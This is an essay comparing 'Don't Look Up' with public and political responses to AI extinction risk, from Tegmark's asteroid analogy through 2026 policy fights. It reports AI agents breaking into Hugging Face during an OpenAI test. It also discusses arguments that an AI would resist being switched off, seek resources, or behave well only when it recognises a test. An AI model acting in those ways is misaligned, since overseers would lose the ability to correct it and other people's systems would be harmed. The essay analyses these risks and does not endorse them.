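Tegmark's asteroid is also less dangerous than the comet in the film, because it might well miss Earth, whereas the comet will hit unless somebody deflects it. This makes his claim easier to defend, since he only has to show that AI is dangerous enough to justify precautions. It also makes the people he criticises look less ridiculous than President Orlean, because they are ignoring a one-in-ten chance rather than a near certainty.

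He brings in the film between the passages about the asteroid and AI, saying that humanity is living through "Don't Look Up" with "unaligned superintelligence" as the threat. He complains that the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". He reports that many of his scientific colleagues called the film their favourite ever because it offered comic relief after years of seeing their advice ignored. He knows McKay meant it as a satire on climate change but thinks it "an even better parody of humanity's reaction to the rise of AI".

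In his summary of the plot, he writes that the astronomers have a workable plan but that it loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political expediency. He leaves out that Orlean's government launches the mission and then calls it back. He mentions the mining scheme later, in one of thirteen replies to the warning, all recast as remarks about an asteroid.

| Reply to the warning | Position on AI that it stands for |
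|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | AI can never match human intelligence, which only brains can have |
| "It won't hit us for a long time" | AGI is decades away |
| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Talk of extinction takes attention from bias, lost jobs, surveillance and other harms |
| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | AI will reach roughly human level and stay there for a long time |
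| "The asteroid will almost stop" | Language models are unlikely to improve themselves quickly |
| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | Superintelligence would be kind, or have no goals, or remain a tool |
| "We've already taken all necessary precautions" | The companies are being careful enough |
| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | AI will bring too many benefits to hold it back |
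| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | If America pauses, China will win |
| "Don't talk about the asteroid" | Companies, researchers and journalists avoid the subject |
| "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid" | Humanity deserves to die out |
| "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" | AI would be our worthy successor |
| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can prevent superintelligence |

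### Does he answer the other side?

Recasting a position this way doesn't refute it. "There is no asteroid" sounds foolish because Tegmark has just told readers to suppose that the asteroid exists, but people really do disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. Any refutation has to come from the text under each heading, and some of it is much better than the rest.

He does answer the claim that only brains can be intelligent. He argues that intelligence is a matter of processing information, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. He calls the opposing view "carbon chauvinism" and invites anyone who holds it to predict in public which tasks AI will never manage. This argument works against people who think AGI is impossible, but it doesn't address the more common view that AGI is possible and present methods won't produce it.

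Tegmark also responds well to the claim that "We'll be fine". To people reassured by the idea that an AI can't be conscious or have goals, he asks whether that would comfort someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile. To those who expect more intelligent beings to be kinder, he gives the example of an orangutan whose forest people are clearing. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino not because they hated rhinos, but because they were cleverer and had other plans for its habitat and horns. He argues that a superintelligence would likewise be dangerous because it was competent and had different goals. Almost any open-ended goal would lead it to preserve itself and gather resources. Tegmark doesn't address the objection that no one would have to give it such a goal.

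The essay depends most on Tegmark's reply to people who expect AI to stop near human level. He quotes I. J. Good, a mathematician who warned in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Tegmark adds in brackets that Good's machine is what we now call AGI. But Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", while Tegmark defines AGI as AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Good's machine sounds more like Tegmark's superintelligence, so someone who expects AI to stall near human level could accept the whole quotation without changing their mind.

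Tegmark's own definition of AGI gives him a better argument, because it counts developing AI among the tasks that an AGI can do. On a podcast from The Lever, the news outlet Sirota founded, he told Sirota that Google could replace its thousands of AI developers with machines that need no salary, work around the clock and exist in millions of copies. The time between improvements, he said, might then shrink from years to weeks or hours. A sceptic can reply that research also needs experiments, which take time and computers no matter how many researchers there are, but the two sides would then be arguing about the same step.

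He also answers experts who think language models are unlikely to improve themselves quickly. Good never assumed that the design would stay the same, he says, and better designs must exist, since Einstein's brain beat GPT-4 at physics with far less data and only 12 watts of power. He adds that people multiplied their abilities by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that a better design is possible, not that anyone will find it soon.

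In the same passage, he suggests that experts might be blind to the danger because most AI researchers get money, directly or indirectly, from big technology companies, and because everyone finds it hard to imagine exponential change. That may be true, but it explains a mistake only if the experts have made one. His treatment of "Don't talk about the asteroid" has the same weakness. Nobody offers silence as an argument, so he is accusing companies of fearing regulation and researchers of fearing for their funding. His evidence is that a statement on AI risks by present and past presidents of the largest AI society lists many dangers but leaves out superintelligence.

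On timing, Tegmark relies mostly on other people's forecasts. The AI researcher Andrew Ng joked in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark counters with Hinton, who had cut his own estimate from 20 to 50 years to "20 years or less", and a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*, an article about the essay for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré notes that many experts doubt AGI will ever arrive or expect it to take very long, and she finds Tegmark's answer to them not "the most convincing". She thinks the Microsoft paper, which had not been peer reviewed, reads more like marketing. She is more impressed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Tegmark also cites, because Bengio's warning rests on how little anyone understands existing systems.

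Several of his other answers hold only if he is right about the danger. He says he supports more work on bias, surveillance and the rest, but that none of it will matter if everybody is dead. A critic who thinks extinction very unlikely, and attention scarce, has no reason to accept this. He agrees that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, but only "if it's aligned". To people who say "But China!", he replies that six months would not decide the race, and that nobody wins by building something beyond human control, an objection he later raised against an American AGI programme. The second reply fails if people can control the system, as Karp assumes.

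"We've already taken all necessary precautions" gets the most concrete reply. Tegmark lists four things that, by the conventional wisdom of the past, developers should not do with a powerful AI:

- teach it to write code
- connect it to the internet
- let outsiders build it into their own programs
- start an arms race

He says the industry has done all four. He doesn't blame the people in charge, who he believes have the best intentions, and he quotes Altman describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". He thinks competition stops them from acting on their fears, because "No player can pause alone".

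He deals with the last few quickly. He says misanthropes have no right to doom everyone else, whatever their opinion of humanity. He thinks people who welcome AI as our successor should consider how many kinds of mind are possible, and how few of them would have anything like human compassion. He tells those who call superintelligence inevitable that not trying is the surest way to fail. That is a reasonable reply to someone who has given up, but it doesn't explain how rival companies and governments would agree to stop.

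The comparison is awkward on this last point. Tegmark can ask for a pause because superintelligence will arrive only if people keep building it, whereas an asteroid would arrive regardless. His closing image fits his argument better. He says humanity is racing towards a cliff but still has time to slow down, and he ends with "Just look up!", the slogan of the film's astronomers.

### A good way to explain the danger?

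Advocates mostly liked Tegmark's essay as a way to explain AI risk to newcomers. One who shared it online called it a favourite piece to send them, since anyone can see that an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everybody is bad. TIME had recently published a much harsher article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and this advocate thought the public would accept Tegmark's more easily.

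The same advocate thought the asteroid would be hard for opponents to turn to their own advantage. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who rejects talk of extinction, prefers to compare making AI safe with making aeroplanes safe, suggesting that engineers will solve the problems as they go. An asteroid allows no practice runs, so part of its appeal was that it excluded this rival analogy. The officials in Khong's study of the Vietnam War had likewise settled most of a policy by choosing a comparison. The asteroid's success in debate is therefore little evidence of which picture is accurate, and LeCun could complain that it assumes what he denies.

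Others in the discussion had reservations. One thought the essay needed a clearer call to action, such as a ban on training models larger than GPT-4. Tegmark does defend the six-month pause, but he devotes far more of the essay to what other people say. Another participant pointed out that he holds some odd opinions, which might make him less persuasive as a respectable scientist.

Tegmark continued to use the film on The Lever's podcast, where he insisted that the asteroid was superintelligence, not the loss of jobs. He said that in countless interviews since the open letter, journalists had happily talked about jobs or misinformation but called superintelligence too speculative and too far off. He said he had wanted to answer, "So long term about like two years from now." Those two years have since passed. He also told Sirota that he might have predicted the reaction to his warnings if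 he had seen the film earlier. He had been raising the alarm for about nine years and had never imagined that people would be so relaxed about it.

In September 2023 TIME asked him which science-fiction book or film best represents the most likely AI future. He chose "Don't Look Up", "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". The film ends with nearly everyone dead, so this was a gloomier claim than he made in the essay, where the film stood for bad habits that people still had time to change.

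By 2026 the comparison had spread well beyond American readers. Late that year, a columnist for the South Korean broadcaster SBS retold the film's plot and wrote that the company's annual forum had been full of warnings that AI is the comet. Yudkowsky, the keynote speaker, called for an international agreement to slow AI down and wanted South Korea, a major exporter of the memory chips that AI needs, to keep them out of unlicensed facilities. The columnist doubted that America and China would ever agree or could check on each other, and noted that even the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has not restrained every country. The column still ended by urging readers to "look up". By this point the phrase meant little more than paying attention, which people could do while doubting every proposed remedy.

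### What the film's makers say

Sirota, whose joke about an asteroid gave McKay the idea for the film, has welcomed the comparison with AI, though with reservations. He told The Lever's listeners in 2023 that he had worried about AI since seeing "The Terminator" as a child. In 2026 he appeared on Doom Debates, a show whose host, Liron Shapira, puts the chance of doom at 50%. In the transcript, *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira tells Sirota that he is in the position of the film's scientists, with perhaps a few years left instead of six months.

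Sirota replied that the warnings from people like Hinton should be "front of mind right now". He complained that American politicians were barely discussing them, and that the Trump administration was trying to deregulate AI and stop the states from regulating it. "That is when I feel like I'm inside of our movie," he said. Shapira also played a video that cuts between Isherwell boasting about the comet's minerals and people talking about the riches AI will bring. One of them values AGI at $15 quadrillion or more, about a hundred times what the comet is worth in the film. Sirota thought the scene now satirised real conversations.

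He was much less sure about superintelligence. The idea terrified him because of how humans have treated other species, but he said he was not a technologist and did not "feel qualified to know how real the prospect of superintelligence actually is". He also suspected that AI companies predicting enormous job losses were making a sales pitch to investors.

Shapira asked Sirota, one of the people behind "Don't Look Up", for his p(doom), which in debates about AI usually means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable. Sirota said he was "not a doomer" and pointed out that the world had survived some 80 years with nuclear weapons. Later he put his figure at "way higher than 10%". That figure covered doom from any cause, because Shapira had explained the term to him as the probability "that we're doomed", without saying by what. When Shapira asked which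 danger was most likely to doom humanity by 2100, Sirota said he might have named AI a few weeks earlier but was now more worried about nuclear war, because of the situation in Iran.

Sirota also reads the film more broadly than people who apply it to a single danger. He told Shapira that its real subject is whether a society can still concentrate on what matters, and not necessarily the climate, the pandemic or AI. He recalled "WarGames", a 1983 film about a computer with control of America's nuclear missiles, which he said frightened President Reagan and helped lead to new laws on computer security. He doubted that any film could do that now. He took hope from polls showing that people distrusted AI and the big technology companies, even if they could not say exactly why. He called "Don't Look Up" cautionary, not a prophecy, and said of its final scene, in which the astronomers sit down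 to a last meal, that "I don't think we're all at the dinner table" yet.

McKay seems to have said little or nothing in public about AI as the comet. When asked about technology billionaires in *The Carbon Brief Interview* (Hickman, 2024), he called Musk a "fraud", but his complaint was that Musk doesn't understand the climate. He still described the film as a climate story in *LOOK UP AND LOOK AROUND* (Tahir, 2026), an interview in a Pakistani newspaper on 4 October 2026. He said that the film's leaders, news media and billionaires either don't care about the comet or want to profit from it, and that this was "exactly what happened".

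He came closest to the wider reading when he told Hickman that he had been calling the silence about the climate the "Great Silence" but now preferred the "Great Pretend". People, he said, were pretending not to see "a host of the issues or catastrophes", not just the climate. He did not name the others, and went straight back to the climate.

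## Have governments, the press and companies responded as they do in "Don't Look Up"?

One exchange at the White House could almost have been a scene in "Don't Look Up". On 30 March 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary whether the government would regulate AI. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration had addressed several of the letter's concerns in a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

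Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", but did not name him. He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked again: "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She went back to the comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times in all, and ended by thanking him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's recent detention of an American journalist. Shapira put a clip of the exchange at the start of his interview with Sirota.

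The scene resembles both the film's cheerful television hosts and Orlean's "sit tight and assess". But Doocy played the question partly for laughs, and Jean-Pierre was responding to one man's forecast, not to an orbit that could be checked. She also said that the administration was taking the subject "very seriously", which could have been an empty phrase, but events over the next seven months suggest that it was at least partly true.

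### The order and its repeal

In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for a new agency to license the most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. That remark would fit in McKay's film, though the senators were at least asking an executive how to regulate his industry. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei signed it.

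On 30 October, seven months after the briefing, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That same week, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Scientists and executives gave their warning in the spring and governments had acknowledged it by the autumn, whereas in the film Orlean does nothing until there is a scandal.

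Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. That July he published his AI Action Plan, along with orders to speed up data centre construction and promote American AI exports (Akin, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). He did not issue a fuller order on AI oversight until June 2026, more than 16 months after the repeal (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order, Fortune (2026) reported.

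The repeal only loosely resembles the film's cancelled mission. Orlean recalls her own mission, while Trump revoked his predecessor's order after winning an election. Her mission would probably have worked, whereas few people thought Biden's order was enough to make superintelligence safe. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government itself. Its rules for the most powerful models mostly gave officials information, so repealing it was more like closing an observatory than recalling a rocket. That is still a bad idea if you think advanced AI may be dangerous.

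### From "negative forces" to an accord

Trump's first response to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 looks much more like the film. The next day, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him about slowing down AI. He answered that "negative forces" were behind the warnings and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His vice-president, JD Vance, was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

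Trump did have an argument that Orlean lacks, which was that slowing down would let China overtake America. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same about a moratorium. No country would gain from a comet arriving sooner, so nobody in the film has to weigh the danger against falling behind a rival. Trump and Johnson also conceded more than the posts suggest. AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation, without saying what kind, and that Johnson wanted "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". When a reporter asked Trump whether he was minimising the risks, he said, "I'm not downplaying."

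On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord also said that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies could "define what counts as safety". The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

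That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

After a later meeting with officials, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. These commitments are weak, but a president who believed only in a conspiracy would have done less.

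### One country, two parties

The film shows little of legislatures, but in 2026 much of the response came from Congress. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive. Both accounts were fair, because many members wanted to do something but didn't agree on what.

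In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The poll combines the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. Still, fear of AI has not divided people as neatly as the comet does in the film. Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, have all warned about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that a Republican and two Democrats will lead a new AI safety caucus in the House with more than two dozen members.

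Even so, no law had come out of this by early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face. Trump will remain president during the new Congress and may veto what it passes. A pessimist could say that the film's government did more, since it launched a rocket.

Other governments have disagreed with Washington. MercoPress reports that at the United Nations in September, Britain's Andy Burnham wanted every country to follow the same principles and standards, while Trump and Javier Milei, Argentina's president, opposed regulating AI before it had done harm. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows Trump taking a similar position days after a summit with Xi Jinping. The film is a closer analogy here, because its governments never manage a joint mission, and America leaves Russia, India and China to mount their own.

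### What did the press do?

In July 2026 the newsletter writer gcoleman86 (2026) complained in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* that the Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies had drawn little interest. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C plus, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The writer wrongly described this as the industry grading itself, when the institute is Tegmark's and campaigns against the industry's plans. The complaint about attention was reasonable at the time, but it stayed true for only two months.

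The commentator Jonathan Cook thinks Coxon's resignation changed everything. He writes that warnings from inside the industry "had tended to make little impact on media or public discourse" until then, and that people mostly debated jobs, data centres and the hope of abundance (Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*). He gives no count of articles, and major publications had already covered such warnings. TIME published Yudkowsky in 2023, and the New York Times reported Hinton's departure from Google. Tegmark's complaint that journalists would talk about jobs but thought superintelligence too speculative is probably a better description of those years.

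The story was widely covered in September 2026. AP, NPR and the BBC reported on it, CNN questioned Johnson about a moratorium, and Altman gave Fortune an interview. The film's hosts want to keep things light and move on to celebrity gossip, but it would be hard to say the same of this coverage. Much of the press had moved on to the better argument over whether the warnings were true and whom they served.

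The film does seem right about how hard it is to deliver a warning. Mindy loses Orlean in technical detail, and Dibiasky shouts and is ridiculed. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) finds versions of both problems in AI researchers. Hubinger, he thinks, mentioned human extinction like "a fun little factoid". Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, buried a frightening forecast in paragraphs of dry qualifications. Wennerberg also describes asking, at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed, as the reporters had in 2023, even though it was already critical of AI.

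### A comet that people build

AI researchers and companies could stop the thing they warn about by not building it, whereas Dibiasky, an astronomer, needs the government because only the government has rockets. When Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That was a reasonable reply to chief executives, though it would be ridiculous to say to an astronomer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work without anyone's permission.

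But a company can stop only itself, not its competitors. Altman said that the companies would need the government's help "for international coordination", and American companies may also need legal protection before they can agree to slow down together. So Sacks was right about a single company's next training run, but he had no answer to the race between companies. The comparison with a comet misses this problem because the film's comet is a natural object, not something that competing companies are building.

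People who build AI also sometimes talk as though it were a comet heading for Earth. Alexandr Wang's announcement that superintelligence was on its way resembles something Mindy might say about the comet. But in the same post, Common Dreams reports, he asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who takes the film literally may accept that assumption without noticing, and conclude that only the deflection plan is left to discuss. But people are building AI, so the most direct remedy is for them to build it more slowly, or not at all.

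### What do the people warning gain?

The film's astronomers have nothing to sell. Mindy does become a celebrity and a presidential adviser, and for a while this leads him to defend the mining plan, but nobody could reasonably think he invented the comet to raise money for his observatory. Amodei, Altman and Musk all sell AI, and people who doubt their warnings usually point this out first.

Critics have suggested motives besides publicity. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic", because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Vance's Trojan horse comparison suggests that big companies might want rules that hurt smaller ones. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither makes the warning false. The first rather supports it, because a company only fears liability for a cyberattack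 if it thinks one could happen.

A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up by making it. Altman told Fortune that he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and technology-related stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. But The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI industry has spent millions on elections through committees that oppose federal rules. The article is partisan and doesn't name the companies that paid, so it doesn't prove that anyone who calls for regulation is also paying to prevent it, though voters could reasonably ask each of them whether they are.

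Many of the people warning about AI also have much less to gain from it. Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". The film needs only one kind of scientist because its warning rests on telescope observations. With AI, listeners have to consider what each speaker knows and stands to gain, and the people who know the most about the newest systems usually have the largest stake in them.

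### Which mission?

In the film, everyone who takes the comet seriously agrees at first that it should be pushed off course with nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have not agreed on what to do about AI. In September 2026 they had dozens of bills before them, some to regulate AI and others to help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and progressives also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Other members preferred independent testing, compulsory reports of accidents or a "kill switch". Members also disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze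 movement of the 1980s, to halt all work on the most advanced AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it, would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that their operators offer to other people, and it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The agents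 that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside one of OpenAI's own tests and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

A senator who votes against a particular AI bill may still take the risks of AI seriously. The bill could be badly drafted, or the senator could think another would work better. "Don't Look Up" has no such character, because anyone who opposes the mission to deflect the comet wants to make money or has stopped believing in the comet.

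Disagreement can also be a convenient excuse for doing nothing. Several ideas recur in the rival proposals, including outside audits and compulsory incident reports, and even the companies have accepted auditors in the accord. Congress could pass these measures without deciding whether to ban superintelligence, so the lack of one agreed mission is a better reason to oppose a ban than to oppose every proposal.

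### Are the doubters in denial?

The people in the film who won't look up are denying a comet they could see. Calling an AI researcher a denier for doubting that AI threatens human extinction assumes that it does, which is the point in dispute. Researchers have various reasons for their doubt, some of them good.

Yann LeCun thinks people wrongly assume that an intelligent system would want to take control. He argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and that machines need not be built with it. Russell replies, in Common Dreams' summary, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone. LeCun can answer that engineers will give their systems limits as well as goals. The dispute is then about whether engineers know how to make those limits hold, which is a much narrower question than whether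 the comet in "Don't Look Up" exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more practical reason. They expect people to give an AI system power gradually, after it has proved reliable in less important work, so they think a system that badly misunderstood what people wanted would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything vital. Those who fear extinction reply that a sufficiently capable system might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that companies racing each other might not wait for proof of reliability.

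Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. OpenAI's agents misbehaved while they were still in testing, people found out, and nobody died, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the danger came from the test itself, for which OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It is hard to call testing a safe way to learn about failures if those failures can reach other people's computers.

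Some critics think AI systems are too stupid. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) says that language models only make statistical predictions from their data. It gives the example of a con artist who claimed all over the internet to be a San Francisco 49ers player. When his victims checked, a search engine's AI confirmed the claim. This is a good reason not to trust AI with important decisions, but it doesn't show that AI can't be dangerous, since software that wrongly confirms a con artist's story may still be able to break into a computer. The article isn't complacent, because it warns of a different disaster in which people give unintelligent systems control over critical matters.

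The science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that talk of apocalypse invites people to ignore data centres and AI in warfare while executives get rich. The evidence from 2026 gives little support to the fear of distraction. In the month when extinction was most in the news, data centres were also a major election issue, and Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to take up data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights alongside the safety of the most advanced models. Lennard's point about executives getting rich still stands.

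The headline summary of Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* makes the sceptic's simplest point, that something terrible doesn't have to happen just because we can imagine it. That is true, and the film can't be used to refute it, because McKay's story assumes that the comet is real. People who give such reasons are not behaving like Orlean's supporters. Trump came closer when he said, without giving a reason, that the warnings were about "things that won't happen".

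### Who is mining the comet?

People find Isherwell the easiest part of the film to match to AI. The AI industry also has billionaires who expect to earn fortunes from something others fear, and they have lunch at the White House. The analogy is complete only if someone's stake in AI has also caused a president to abandon a remedy.

Musk is a poor match for Isherwell. He is a major Republican donor with an AI company, but in September 2026 he and Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, which the president rejected. Isherwell never asks anyone to be careful with the comet. An executive who warns that his own product could kill everyone, but keeps building it, resembles Dibiasky in giving the warning and Isherwell in pursuing the project anyway.

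Jensen Huang of Nvidia is a much better candidate for Isherwell. He has condemned predictions of armageddon, he sells the chips that everyone in the AI race needs, and he has cultivated a close relationship with Trump, as Isherwell does with President Orlean. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Huang resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump and Vance then pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and the directors did so 11 days after he left.

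The remedy in this case was a limit on chip sales to China, which would help to prevent extinction only if it were part of a wider slowdown, as Amodei thinks it should be. Unlike the film's mining plan, the chip sales stalled. The government approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In the film, a scandal gets the mission launched and a magnate gets it cancelled. In this case, the magnate's own scandal led members of both parties to push for tighter limits, with support from Johnson and from Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House.

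The profit motive probably works on Trump more broadly than through any one friend. AP describes him as seeing AI as critical to global competition and as an engine for the American stock market. At the signing of the accord, he repeatedly praised the executives for a technology that would produce "unbelievable growth". Gentner's notation needs different entries to fit this:

```
CAUSE [ PROFIT-FROM (investors, AI), REJECT (president, limits) ]
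```

The link is plausible, but Trump talks about China at least as much, and he might have rejected limits for that reason alone. If the entry is right, the problem is harder than the one in the film. Orlean only had to refuse one donor, while a president who slowed AI down would have to accept losses for everyone with a pension in the stock market. AI is also already useful, whereas nobody in the film gets any metal from the comet.

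The AI companies resemble Isherwell most closely on a smaller point, independent checks on their technology. In the film, once Orlean has cancelled the mission, the Earth is doomed because BASH's machines don't work and no independent scientist has had the chance to find that out. The AI companies have promised to let auditors in, which Isherwell never did, but they will hire those auditors themselves, under an accord with no penalties for breaking it.

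## How does the chance of disaster in each film compare with the estimates for AI?

In "Don't Look Up", Mindy tells President Orlean that the comet is 99.78% certain to hit Earth. Her staff are relieved that it isn't 100%, and she suggests calling it 70% and moving on, then decides to "sit tight and assess". In "Oppenheimer", General Groves asks shortly before the Trinity test whether it could destroy the world. Oppenheimer tells him that the chance is "near zero", though Groves would have preferred zero.

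People who warn about AI most often mention a 10% chance of disaster, which is far from the chance in either film. That figure comes from asking people what they think. Mindy gets his by measuring the comet's positions and working out its orbit, and Oppenheimer's "near zero" comes from comparing how fast very hot air gains energy with how fast it loses it.

### Could the bomb have set fire to the air?

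The worry dates from 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Edward Teller's calculations had suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says he told other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe concluded that the runaway reaction would not happen.

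Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but in hot enough air they collide so hard that some react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make it react too, the reaction would spread. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes through the cooler, transparent air outside. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

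In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020, Bethe gave general readers a simpler argument, comparing the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. Nuclear reactions would be less frequent near the bomb than in a star, and even stars burn slowly. The sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if it did not keep making more.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They wrote it in 1946, a year after Trinity, so the people at the test were relying on earlier work. The report's main quantity is a ratio:

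```
safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second
```

If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger, such as that practically every collision between two fast enough nuclei would set off a reaction. Even so, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains", as quoted by Inside Science.

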